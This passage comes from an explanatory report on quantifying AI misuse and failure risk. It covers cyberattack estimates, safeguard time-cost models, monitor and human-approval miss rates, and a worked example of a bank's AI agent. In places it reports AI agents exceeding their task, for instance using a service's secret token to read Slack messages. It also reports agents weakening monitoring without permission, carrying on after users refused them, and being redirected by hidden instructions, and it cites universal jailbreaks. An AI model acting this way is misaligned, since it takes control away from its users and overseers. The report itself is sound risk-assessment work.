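In this example, 80% of the attackers who get through the first stage are skilled, so 58% of them get through the second. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.58 gives the correct answer, 29%. The reply works as long as the experts picture the attackers who are left at each stage. If they picture a typical attacker every time, the product will be too low.

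Conditional probabilities also don't account for connections between the stages and the other factors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people might attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, which their simulation doesn't include. They also note that if evaluators failed to bring out a model's full ability, the risk estimate would be too low in every scenario. Averaging over scenarios wouldn't correct this error.

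Multiplying stage probabilities can give a very different estimate from measuring success in a simulation. Anterola and colleagues multiplied the stage probabilities in SaferAI's small-company ransomware scenario and got an 8.4% chance of completing an attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten runs, or 60%. Anterola and colleagues treat both figures as estimates of the same quantity and don't explain the sevenfold gap, though they acknowledge that the difficult stages differ between the two attacks. They used the 60% figure to estimate global losses. If they had used 8.4%, the two types of attack that the figure applies to would contribute $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

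### Measuring attackers' costs instead

Another approach is to measure how much a model reduces the time, money or skill an attack takes. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) compares this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods. The Google DeepMind team studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack as the basket. The team then used records of past attacks and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill. Murray and colleagues describe a bottleneck in this method as any stage that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

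Evaluators then test how much a model reduces the cost of each bottleneck. If one stage accounts for 60% of an attack's cost and a model makes that stage 80% cheaper, the whole attack becomes 48% cheaper. The same improvement at a stage that accounts for 4% of the cost would make the attack only about 3% cheaper, however high the benchmark score.

A defender can use this to see which stages to make expensive again, but estimating expected losses also requires an assumption about how attackers would respond to lower costs. If the groups in the sector example spent the same total amount as before, a 48% saving would pay for about 1,920 attempts instead of 1,000, and expected losses would rise from $20 million to $38 million. If fear of arrest or a lack of infrastructure limited them, rather than money, the number of attempts might not change. In SaferAI's study, both appear in the language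 model's output as reasons why AI would not greatly increase the number of attempts per attacker.

Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities to costs because cost combines money, time and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one unit. They see the two approaches as complementary. An analyst could use cost savings to estimate the number of attempts and expert judgement to estimate their chance of success.

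### From global losses to one sector

The baseline for a single sector is often the hardest figure to find. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the worldwide total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, according to a summary by Anterola and colleagues. The estimate combines global spending on cybersecurity with results from two surveys, one of British businesses and one of individuals in the United States, both scaled up to the whole world.

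Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, from 859,532 complaints, far below the global estimate of about $500 billion a year. Many victims never report a crime, and the FBI's figure is not a worldwide total. The global estimate also includes the cost of responding to attacks and defending against them. The choice of baseline affects policy as well as sector estimates. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* raises the possibility of requiring protections once AI increases cybercrime by 10%. That increase would be $50 billion a year using the global estimate but $1.7 billion using the FBI's figure.

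To estimate a sector's losses from a global total, an analyst has to decide which losses are relevant and what share of them the sector suffers. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. Ransomware and data theft from companies account for $205 billion. If the invented sector earned 0.01% of global business revenue and suffered losses in proportion, its share would be $20.5 million. With the uncertainty in the global total alone, that share could be anywhere from about $4 million to $41 million. If criminals targeted the sector three times as heavily as its revenue suggests, the central estimate would be about $62 million.

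The $20.5 million is very close to the $20 million from counting attempts, but an analyst shouldn't take the match as confirmation. Anterola and colleagues chose the number of attempts, success rate and damage for each type of attack so that the total across all ten types would be $500 billion, which means that an overestimate in one place is offset by an underestimate in another. They also treat the whole $500 billion as damage from successful attacks, although part of it is spending on defence. An analyst who has insurance claims or incident records for a sector should start from those and use the global figure only as a rough check.

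Anterola and colleagues then estimate how much damage a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. For each type of attack, they multiply the extra attempts by their success rate and the damage per success. With stolen passwords, for example, they assume 16 million extra attempts a year, a 12% success rate and $10,000 per success, which comes to $19.2 billion. On these illustrative assumptions, the total for all ten types is $67.9 billion, about 14% of the baseline.

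Most of that total does not depend on the model's test results. The simulated network provided the success rate for two of the ten types of attack, and those two contribute $18 billion. If the model had never completed the simulated attack, the estimate would still have been about $50 billion, nearly all of it from common, unsophisticated crimes for which the researchers assumed how much the model would help.

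The calculation also leaves out the higher success rate of attacks that would have happened anyway, which the sector example includes. It counts only the damage from extra attempts. Leaving out the same effect in the sector example would reduce the marginal risk from $40 million to $20 million. If existing attackers also reached the success rates that Anterola and colleagues assume for extra attempts at the six less sophisticated types of attack, the global increase would be about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion.

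Better defences would lower the estimate. Anterola and colleagues assume that defenders gain nothing from AI, although they believe defensive AI is most advanced against the common crimes that make up 73% of their total. If defensive AI prevented half of the added damage from those crimes, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. All these figures are for a model open to the public. Anterola and colleagues apply a separate multiplier when access is more restricted.

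## Accounting for safeguards and access conditions

AISI's tests on its hardest cyber range and Active Site's laboratory trial both used models with safeguards switched off. Deploying the same models with safeguards on will usually pose less risk than these results suggest, and an analyst has to estimate how much less.

### Why a block rate is the wrong multiplier

If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests in a test, someone who needs a single answer and makes 100 independent tries will still get it 63% of the time. Dividing the unguarded risk by 100 would therefore underestimate the remaining risk unless everyone made only one request.

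The shortcut can also underestimate a safeguard's effect. If a project needs dozens of answers and a person loses their account after a few blocked requests, they may give up, so a filter that stops only half of all requests could prevent most of the harm. Other people will take their questions to a different model or carry on without one. The risk depends on what people do after a refusal, which a block rate doesn't measure.

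### Measuring safeguards in time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure safeguards by how much time they cost a would-be misuser. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as a way to connect red-team results to decisions about releasing a model. It covers novices following one route to harm, and needs four inputs:

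1. Curves showing a novice's probability of success after a given amount of time, without the model and with an unguarded version of it. Experts estimate these, partly from capability evaluations.
2. The extra time it takes to get past the safeguards, which a red team measures.
3. The distribution of how long would-be misusers will keep trying before they give up.
4. The number of attempts a year and the damage from each success.

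The risk in each situation is again N × p × h, with the probability of success averaged over the times people are willing to spend:

**R = aD∫p(t)f(t)dt**

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the success curve and f(t) is the distribution of effort. The published formula for the risk without AI contains the curve for the unguarded model, which must be a misprint, since under the definitions given it should contain the curve for people working without AI. Safeguards increase the time needed to reach a given chance of success. If a novice needs four weeks with an unguarded model to reach a 4% chance, and getting past the safeguards takes three more weeks, they reach 4% after seven weeks.

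To measure how much time safeguards add, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm, and red-teamers try to get useful answers from the guarded model. A grader compares each answer with what the unguarded model would have given. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer fulfils and how long it takes. Constant account bans would disrupt the test, so red-teamers keep their accounts, and the developer adds a time penalty whenever a real user would have been banned. A separate team measures how long that penalty should be.

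Clymer and colleagues want red-team members to be more skilled than the novices, to have equipment at least as good, and to be paid well if they succeed. The time measured for the red team should then be shorter than a novice would need, which makes the risk estimate cautious.

### An example with three groups

In this invented example, 100 people a year attempt the same harmful project. Each week of work raises a person's chance of success by 0.25 percentage points without the model and by 1 point with a version that has no safeguards. Getting past the safeguards takes three weeks, after which the model is as useful as the version without them.

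| | Give up after 4 weeks | Give up after 12 weeks | Give up after 40 weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Expected successes without the model | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| With the unguarded model | 3.20 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| With the guarded model | 0.80 | 1.35 | 1.85 | 4.00 |
| Added by the guarded model | 0 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.25 |

The model adds 5.25 successes a year without safeguards and 2.25 with them, so the safeguards remove 57% of the added risk. An analyst who relied on a 99% block rate would have estimated 0.05 added successes a year, which is about 40 times too low.

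The safeguards remove all the added risk from the least persistent group but only a tenth of it from the most persistent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) similarly argues that safeguards on open models can deter opportunistic users even though sophisticated users can remove them. The overall reduction in risk therefore depends heavily on how persistent people are, which no red team can measure. If 20 of the 100 people kept going for 40 weeks and only 65 gave up after four, the same safeguards would remove just 32% of the added risk.

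Risk also depends on whether people have to get past the safeguards once or repeatedly. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to close newly discovered holes. If these updates meant that every week of useful work required another week of getting past safeguards, the most persistent group would have 1.0 expected successes instead of 1.85.

The formula can underestimate the chance of success when safeguards take very long to get past. If getting past them took 3.5 weeks, the formula would give the least persistent group a 0.5% chance, lower than the 1% they have without the model. In reality they would stop using the model, so an analyst should never let the estimated success rate with safeguards fall below the rate without the model.

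Real measurements suggest that a large improvement in safeguards may not reduce the risk much. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says its red team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These techniques override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. For biological misuse, finding one took about 40 times as much expert time in one model as in another released six months earlier. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours. In the example, a seven-hour delay would remove only about 3% of the added risk, because even the least persistent people are willing to spend four weeks. Novices would probably need much longer than AISI's experts, though, and AISI notes that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answers are accurate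 or usable by a novice.

Safeguards can also fail suddenly after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak becoming available to everyone. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit because attempts to cause harm take time. A developer that responded within one month would therefore have acted soon enough. They acknowledge that relying on a quick response wouldn't work for harms that someone could cause in a few days.

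Clymer and colleagues' model assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it leaves out people who never try because they fear the developer will report them to the police, and people who try only because a capable AI model exists. They call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

### A multiplier for access conditions

Anterola and colleagues use a simpler method to estimate cybercrime losses. They start with the harm a model would add if anyone could use it through a public API, then scale that harm by an exposure multiplier for each way of releasing the model, with the public API set at 1.

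| Release condition | Multiplier for the least skilled attackers | Multiplier for the most skilled attackers | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights (anyone can download the model) | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

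Open weights have a multiplier above 1 because people can copy and modify the model and remove its safeguards. For vetted access, the multiplier rises with skill because a state can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than an amateur can. In principle, each value comes from a formula:

**multiplier = access × capability retained × throughput × detection failure + leakage**

But Anterola and colleagues did not measure these factors. They describe the values in the table as "uncited author priors", so the $0.32 billion is not evidence that vetting works. The calculation is more useful in reverse. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, access conditions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. An auditor could then check whether a vetting scheme achieves this, using data on how often it accepts false identities or lets attackers take over accounts.

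The values for safety filters look doubtful because they imply that filters hold back the most skilled attackers more than the least skilled, when one would expect the opposite. The time-cost model could replace such guesses with estimates based partly on measurement. In the three-group example, the overall multiplier is 2.25/5.25, or 0.43, and the group multipliers range from 0 for the least persistent group to 0.9 for the most persistent. Applying both methods to the same safeguards would count their effect twice.

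### Approval and monitoring as conditional probabilities

For ordinary failures, nobody is trying to get past the safeguards, so an analyst can treat each check as a probability. With an automated monitor followed by a human reviewer, the calculation is:

**P(error gets through) = P(error) × P(monitor misses it, given an error) × P(reviewer approves it, given that the monitor missed it)**

As with the stages of a cyberattack, multiplying the overall miss rates gives the wrong answer if the misses are correlated. If the monitor and the reviewer each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. That rises to 5% if the reviewer misses half of the errors the monitor missed.

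Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of the company's coding agent that shows this kind of correlation. In the study, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the agent's actions, and Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 937 (89%). Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers caught only six (5%). A second check by these testers would therefore have added even less protection than their low overall catch rate suggests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects.

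Safeguards can also miss more often in the cases that matter most. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A vague instruction could mislead a human reviewer in the same way. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the system on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate significantly above 17%, partly because the classifier did not check some file edits.

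The same problem arises in the earlier pharmacy example, where staff missed 5% of 100 made-up answers a year. Suppose 90 of those answers are obviously wrong and staff miss 1% of them, while the other 10 are plausible and staff miss 41%. The overall miss rate is still 5%. If only the plausible answers can injure a patient, an analyst who applies the 5% rate to them will expect 0.5 dangerous answers a year to get through, when the correct figure is 4.1.

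Reviewers also get worse as they review more. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a human can therefore make a system less safe. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports, and in 80 of those the agent had acted under automatic approval. Users who do review actions may still approve unwanted ones. In one condition tested in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

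Rejecting an action may not stop an agent. A person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent carried on using another approach. An analyst should therefore estimate the probability that an agent gets a harmful action through at some point in a task, not just on the first request.

A hospital can test its reviewers by planting known errors in the assistant's answers and counting how many they catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this method for AI agents. Some of the planted errors should be plausible, and some should appear late in a busy shift. The hospital also needs a way to withdraw missed errors before they reach a patient. To estimate the conditional probability in the formula, it should plant errors that its automated monitor has already missed.

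### When another model offers the same help

Safeguards on one model prevent less harm if people can get similar help elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safeguards barely hindered the tests, and the open models were cheaper to run. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

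Suppose an open model without safeguards is available to the 100 people in the earlier example, and each week of work with it adds 0.8 percentage points to a person's chance of success. If everyone chooses the model that gives them the best chance, the people who give up after four or 12 weeks will use the open model, and only the five most persistent will use the guarded one.

| Question | Expected successes per year |
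|---|---|
| How many successes involve the guarded model? | 1.85 |
| How many more are there than if only the open model existed? | 0.25 |
| How many more are there than if neither model existed? | 4.10 |

The company that runs the guarded model might report 0.25 as its marginal risk, because those five people would have had 1.6 successes with the open model anyway. A government deciding how much to spend on protection against AI misuse needs the 4.10 figure. The 1.85 figure matters to a company worried about its legal liability. All three figures are correct, so an estimate has to state which alternative it assumes.

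Comparing each model only with its competitors can hide a large total risk. If two companies released identical unguarded models, each could correctly say that its model added nothing, although together they would add 5.25 successes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases add up to an unacceptable risk, and says companies or regulators need to set a fixed limit on tolerable risk in advance. A comparison made at release can also become outdated. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if its abilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but says this doesn't settle how much harm the release could cause later.

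GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say in their safety frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. This could mean that a company weakens its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. GovAI points out that the company could misjudge the competitor's model, and that accidents, such as harmful health advice, are likely to increase with the number of users whatever other companies do. For the pharmacy's assistant, another model reduces the marginal risk of a wrong dose only if the hospital would otherwise have used that model.

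## A complete estimate for one deployment, with numbers

Suppose a bank gives its 8,000 employees an AI agent that can search internal systems, change records and prepare payments. The agent carries out 500,000 tasks a year. The bank wants to know how likely the agent is, within a year, to take an unauthorised action that causes a material loss (more than $1 million). The bank and its figures are invented, but published data give some idea of whether the figures are plausible.

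### From the developer's rate to the bank's

The developer has simulated its own deployment and reports 4 unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks. It also gives the breakdown, which is 1 per 100,000 for routine work and 31 per 100,000 for agentic work, with 90% of tasks routine. At the bank only 40% are routine, so reweighting gives a much higher rate:

**0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 31 = 19 per 100,000 tasks**

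The bank's scaffold allows longer runs and more tools than the developer's, and tests in a few scaffolds suggest multiplying by 1.5. That makes 28.5 per 100,000, or about 142 unauthorised actions a year. An automated monitor and a human approver check each action before it takes effect. If 5% of unauthorised actions get past both, and 2% of those cause a material loss, then:

**expected losses per year = 142 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.14**

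The chance of at least one loss is 1 − e^(−0.14), or 13%. An analyst who applied the developer's headline rate of 4 per 100,000 would have expected 20 unauthorised actions and put the chance at 2%. Most of the difference comes from the mix of tasks, which raises the rate almost fivefold.

### Are these inputs plausible?

The agentic rate of 31 per 100,000 is realistic. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 coding-agent tasks from OpenAI's employees with the new model. A monitor flagged 34 of them, or 63 per 100,000, for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, an agent asked to investigate duplicate notifications took a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had 135 flags per 100,000 on the same tasks, so changing the model alone could halve or double the bank's rate.

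Other sources give very different rates, partly because they count different things. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of OpenAI's internal coding runs, which is at most 10 per 100,000, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset, or 1,900 per 100,000. The bank therefore has to use one definition of "unauthorised action" throughout. A broad definition includes many harmless actions, so a smaller share of them would cause a loss. Combining the 1,900 with the bank's 2% would therefore greatly overestimate the risk.

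OpenAI's system card shows how much the scaffold factor can depend on the model. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 38.0% of the time, but only 7.4% of the time when its instructions included a policy on when to ask for confirmation, a fivefold reduction. The same policy reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate from 6.8% to 4.3%, a 1.6-fold reduction. If the developer measured its rates with such a policy in place, the bank must not count those confirmations again as part of its approval step.

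The assumption that only 5% gets past approval looks optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, 110 of 1,053 (10.4%) got past both the classifier and the human testers. After outside red-teamers helped strengthen the classifier, it still missed 7% of their synthetic attacks. If 10% got past approval instead of 5%, the bank's chance of a loss would be 25%. With no monitor and the testers' miss rate of 86%, it would be over 90%.

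There is little direct evidence on how many unauthorised actions cause serious harm. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) classified almost a million actions by agents of Anthropic's customers and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. Irreversibility is an imperfect measure of harm, because an email to a customer is irreversible but usually harmless, and a bank can lose money on a payment it later partly recovers. Among coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, between 2.4% and 6.3% contained production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested, depending on how the actions were approved. The 2% estimate for the bank is therefore plausible but could easily be three times too high or too low.

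The missing rate can't be calculated from incident reports. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in real use and 17 involved enterprise agents, but nobody knows how many tasks those agents completed without incident. The list is more useful for deciding what to test. It includes 27 incidents in which agents took high-impact actions without a suitable check, 27 in which they went beyond their task, and 25 in which they acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong recipient or amount.

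### Employees who misuse the agent

An employee could also use the agent to steal from the bank. Suppose one employee in 4,000 attempts this each year, which makes two attempts, and the agent raises the chance of success from 10% to 15%:

**added successes per year = 2 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.10**

The attempt rate is the least supported input in the estimate. According to a news item published alongside *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), a report from the UK fraud prevention service Cifas, 13% of employees had sold their company login details to a former colleague in the past year or knew someone who had. This is not a rate of attempts, because many employees may know the same seller, and selling a login is different from attempting a theft with an AI agent. If it were used as one, it would mean 1,040 people at the bank instead of two.

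PwC's *Insider Risk* (2026) provides a rough check. It found that 33% of surveyed organisations had reported an insider-related incident in the previous 12 months. The bank's figures imply an 86% chance of at least one attempt in a year and an 18% chance of at least one success without the agent. The survey result falls between these, but a bank of this size would probably have more incidents than a small firm. The rate also changes over time. According to Cifas' *AI fuels surge in identity fraud, as people sell their personal information*, cases in its database of fraud by employees rose 32% in the first half of 2025.

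The calculation assumes that the agent doesn't lead more people to make an attempt. If it raised the number of attempts from two to three a year, there would be 0.45 successes a year with the agent and 0.20 without it, so the agent would add 0.25 successes a year instead of 0.10.

Adding the 0.10 for misuse to the 0.14 for failure could overstate the agent's marginal risk. The misuse figure already excludes thefts that would have succeeded anyway, but the failure figure includes losses that employees might have caused by doing the same tasks themselves. If those losses would have come to 0.05 a year, the agent adds 0.09 through failure and 0.19 in total.

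Neither figure covers outsiders who hide instructions in documents that the agent reads. OpenAI reports that, in one set of such attacks, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time when they had 15 attempts. If ten outsiders a year each made 15 attempts of similar quality, they would redirect the agent about 0.85 times a year before any approval step, so the bank should estimate this risk separately.

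### Combining the uncertainties

The 13% chance of a loss through failure depends on the product of several uncertain numbers. Suppose the bank is 90% confident that the estimated scaffold factor and the developer's forecast are each within a factor of 3 of the true value, and that the estimated share getting past approval is within a factor of 5, which puts that share between 1% and 25%.

Multiplying the three limits would give a factor of 45, but that would require all three errors to be large and in the same direction. If they are independent, they will often partly cancel out. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the standard rule for adding independent errors is to square them, add the squares and take the square root:

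**combined factor = exp(√[(ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 5)²]) = exp(√[1.21 + 1.21 + 2.59]) ≈ 9.4**

The expected number of losses therefore ranges from about 0.015 a year (0.14 ÷ 9.4) to about 1.3 a year (0.14 × 9.4). The chance of at least one loss in a year ranges from 1.5% to 74%.

This rule treats each error as lognormal, so 0.14 losses a year is the median and the average is higher, about 0.36. Averaged over the whole range, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 22%, compared with 13% at the median.

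Positive correlation between the errors would widen the range:

| Correlation between each pair of errors | Combined factor | Range for the chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 1.5% to 74% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 0.6% to 96% |
| 1 | 45 | 0.3% to 99.8% |

Some correlation is likely because long runs give the agent more chances to exceed its instructions and are harder for people to check. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. So if the bank has underestimated the scaffold factor, it has probably also underestimated the share getting past approval.

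The range for forecast error may also be too narrow. Of the 20 forecasts that Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4, 17 were within a factor of 3, which is close to the 90% assumed here. But the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. If forecast errors were lognormal with this range, an error that large would occur less than once in 100,000 forecasts, so very large errors are more common than the formula implies.

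The bank has so far treated its estimate that 2% of actions cause a loss as exact. Giving that estimate an uncertainty of a factor of 3 as well would raise the combined factor to 12 and widen the range for the chance of a loss to between 1.2% and 82%.

### What to measure first

Murray and colleagues suggest spending on the evaluations that would most reduce uncertainty about the risk, and using a sensitivity analysis to find which input most raises the upper end of the estimate. If the errors are independent, each input's share of the uncertainty is its squared logarithm divided by the sum for all inputs. Approval's share is 2.59 ÷ 5.00, or 52%.

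Even a very uncertain input is worth measuring only if the result might change a decision. Suppose each material loss costs $5 million on average, and a second human approver would cost $1 million a year and prevent 80% of the losses. With an average of 0.36 losses a year, the second approver would save about $1.44 million a year, a net gain of $0.44 million, so without further information the bank should pay for one. But if a test showed that very few unauthorised actions get past the existing checks, the bank could do without the second approver and save the $1 million.

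**value of a measurement = average net gain if the bank decides after seeing the result − net gain from the best decision without it**

If the bank could learn before deciding exactly what share gets past approval, its average net gain would rise from $0.44 million to $0.70 million. Measuring that share would therefore be worth up to about $270,000 in the first year.

| Input | Share of uncertainty | Chance of a loss if only this input is at its upper limit | Value of knowing it exactly |
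|---|---|---|---|
| Share getting past approval | 52% | 51% | $270,000 |
| Scaffold factor | 24% | 35% | $140,000 |
| Forecast error | 24% | 35% | $140,000 |

The bank should test its approval step first, which is also the easiest of the three to measure. If the step lets through 5% of unauthorised actions, about 20 of 400 planted ones would get through, enough to estimate the share to within a factor of about 1.4. To see 20 unauthorised actions by the agent itself, the bank would have to run about 70,000 ordinary tasks. After the approval test, the combined uncertainty would fall from a factor of 9.4 to 4.9, and if the estimated share were still 5%, the chance of a loss would range from about 3% to 50%.

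Anthropic's experiment is a good model for the test. It changed only the text of the request that testers saw, so approving the request never ran anything dangerous, and testers didn't know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. For less obvious cases, the bank could copy *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which used tasks that made the user's aim clear but left the target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk unclear. An example for a bank would be a request to "clear the old payment holds" that doesn't specify which customers.

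The value of the test depends on the price of a second approver. If one cost only $50,000 a year, the bank would want it at almost any plausible pass rate, so measuring the rate would do little to improve the decision. The misuse attempt rate also matters a great deal, but the bank has no good way to measure it. Two attempts a year are too few to estimate a rate reliably, even if the bank detected them all.

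The table lists where each input would come from and what information is lost in using it.

| Step | Input | Source of evidence | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | 1 and 31 per 100,000 | Simulated deployment | Actions the grader missed or defined differently |
| Reweighting | 40% routine, 60% agentic | Logs from a pilot | Differences between tasks within each group |
| Scaffold | × 1.5 | Tests in a few other scaffolds | Failures that only the bank's own tools make possible |
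| Volume | 500,000 tasks a year | Logs from a pilot | Changes in use as employees get used to the agent |
| Approval | 5% get through | Supplier's tests and Anthropic's experiment | Fatigue, time pressure and actions that look legitimate |
| Loss | 2% of those | Past incidents and staff judgement | Rare losses far above the average |
| Misuse attempts | 1 per 4,000 employees a year | Judgement, with surveys as a rough check | Undetected attempts and people whom the agent tempts |
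| Misuse success | 10% rising to 15% | Exercise with volunteers | Real motives and fear of being caught |

### Changing the sector or the users

The next table applies the same method to two other invented deployments. In the first, a hospital group uses the agent for appointments, records and orders, and the harm is a serious injury to a patient. In the second, the bank gives the agent only to its 500 software engineers, who do mostly agentic work.

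| Input | Bank, all employees | Hospital group | Bank, engineers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 500,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Routine and agentic shares | 40% and 60% | 80% and 20% | 10% and 90% |
| Rate per 100,000 after reweighting | 19 | 7 | 28 |
| Scaffold factor | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Unauthorised actions per year | 142 | 21 | 210 |
| Share getting past approval | 5% | 5% | 43% |
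| Share of those causing the harm | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected harmful events per year | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.8 |
| Chance of at least one | 13% | 10% | 84% |
| Employees with access | 8,000 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Successful misuse added per year | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The hospital's 10% is close to the bank's 13% only by coincidence, and a regulator who compared only the percentages would miss how the two risks differ. The hospital has far fewer unauthorised actions, but each one that gets through is five times as likely to cause the harm, which is an injury rather than a financial loss.

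For the engineers, approval makes the most difference. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among the most experienced users. If the bank's engineers did this for 40% of their tasks and also bypassed the monitor, and the usual checks missed 5% of unauthorised actions in the other 60%, then 43% of all unauthorised actions would get through. Requiring approval for every task would reduce the chance of a loss from 84% to 19%, if reviewers stayed as careful with the extra requests. Restricting the agent to engineers almost eliminates the added misuse, but only because so few people have access. If engineers are better able to exploit the agent than other employees, the estimate of 0.006 is too low.

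Every column uses the same two rates from the developer, although they may fit some deployments better than others. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's data, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. If the developer's test cases had a similar mix, its agentic rate would mostly reflect coding. The bank's engineers could use that rate with some confidence, but the hospital would need to check it on a sample of its own tasks.

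## How the problem compares with climate downscaling

Climate scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades. Global climate models simulate the whole atmosphere and ocean, and to limit the computation they divide the Earth's surface into cells roughly 100 to 250 km across. *What is Downscaling?*, a guide from the US climate adaptation centre NC CASC, notes that a single cell can cover an entire national park. But a planner deciding how high to build a flood wall needs figures for one valley or one town. Downscaling is the set of methods that produce those local figures.

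A cell's average temperature can hide the conditions that cause harm. *Machine Learning in Climate Downscaling* (2026), a review, gives the example of maize, which can fail to reproduce above 35°C. If a cell contains cool mountain tops and a hot valley floor, its average may stay well below 35°C while the crop in the valley fails. Similarly, in the bank example, the developer's overall rate hid the much higher rate for agentic work.

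Anamitra Saha, a climate researcher quoted in MIT EAPS's *Making climate models relevant for local decision makers*, says that going from coarse to fine resolution means adding information from data or theory. Statistical downscaling relies on data, and dynamical downscaling relies on theory.

### Statistical methods, with one town's temperature

Suppose a planner wants to know how hot July will be in a valley town in 2080. The figures here are invented. In the past, the typical July day was 24°C in the global model's grid cell and 27°C in the town. One July day in ten was above 28°C in the model and above 33°C in the town. For 2080, the model projects a typical July day of 28°C.

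| Method | Calculation | Typical July day in the town, 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta change | Add the model's warming to the town's record: 27 + (28 − 24) | 31°C |
| Simple bias adjustment | Add the model's past error to its future value: 28 + (27 − 24) | 31°C |
| Quantile mapping | Find the rank of 28°C among the model's past days (hottest tenth) and take the town's value at that rank | 33°C |
| Perfect prognosis | Apply a relation fitted to weather records: 27 + 1.2 × (28 − 25) | 30.6°C |

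Delta change and simple bias adjustment give the same average but different daily weather. Delta change keeps the order of hot and cool days in the town's record, while bias adjustment keeps the order in the model's output.

If a town's temperatures vary one and a half times as much as the grid cell's, quantile mapping stretches the long-term warming by the same factor, turning 4 degrees into 6. Maraun, Shepherd and colleagues (2017) say in *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations* that this makes sense only if a correction fitted to day-to-day weather also holds for changes over decades.

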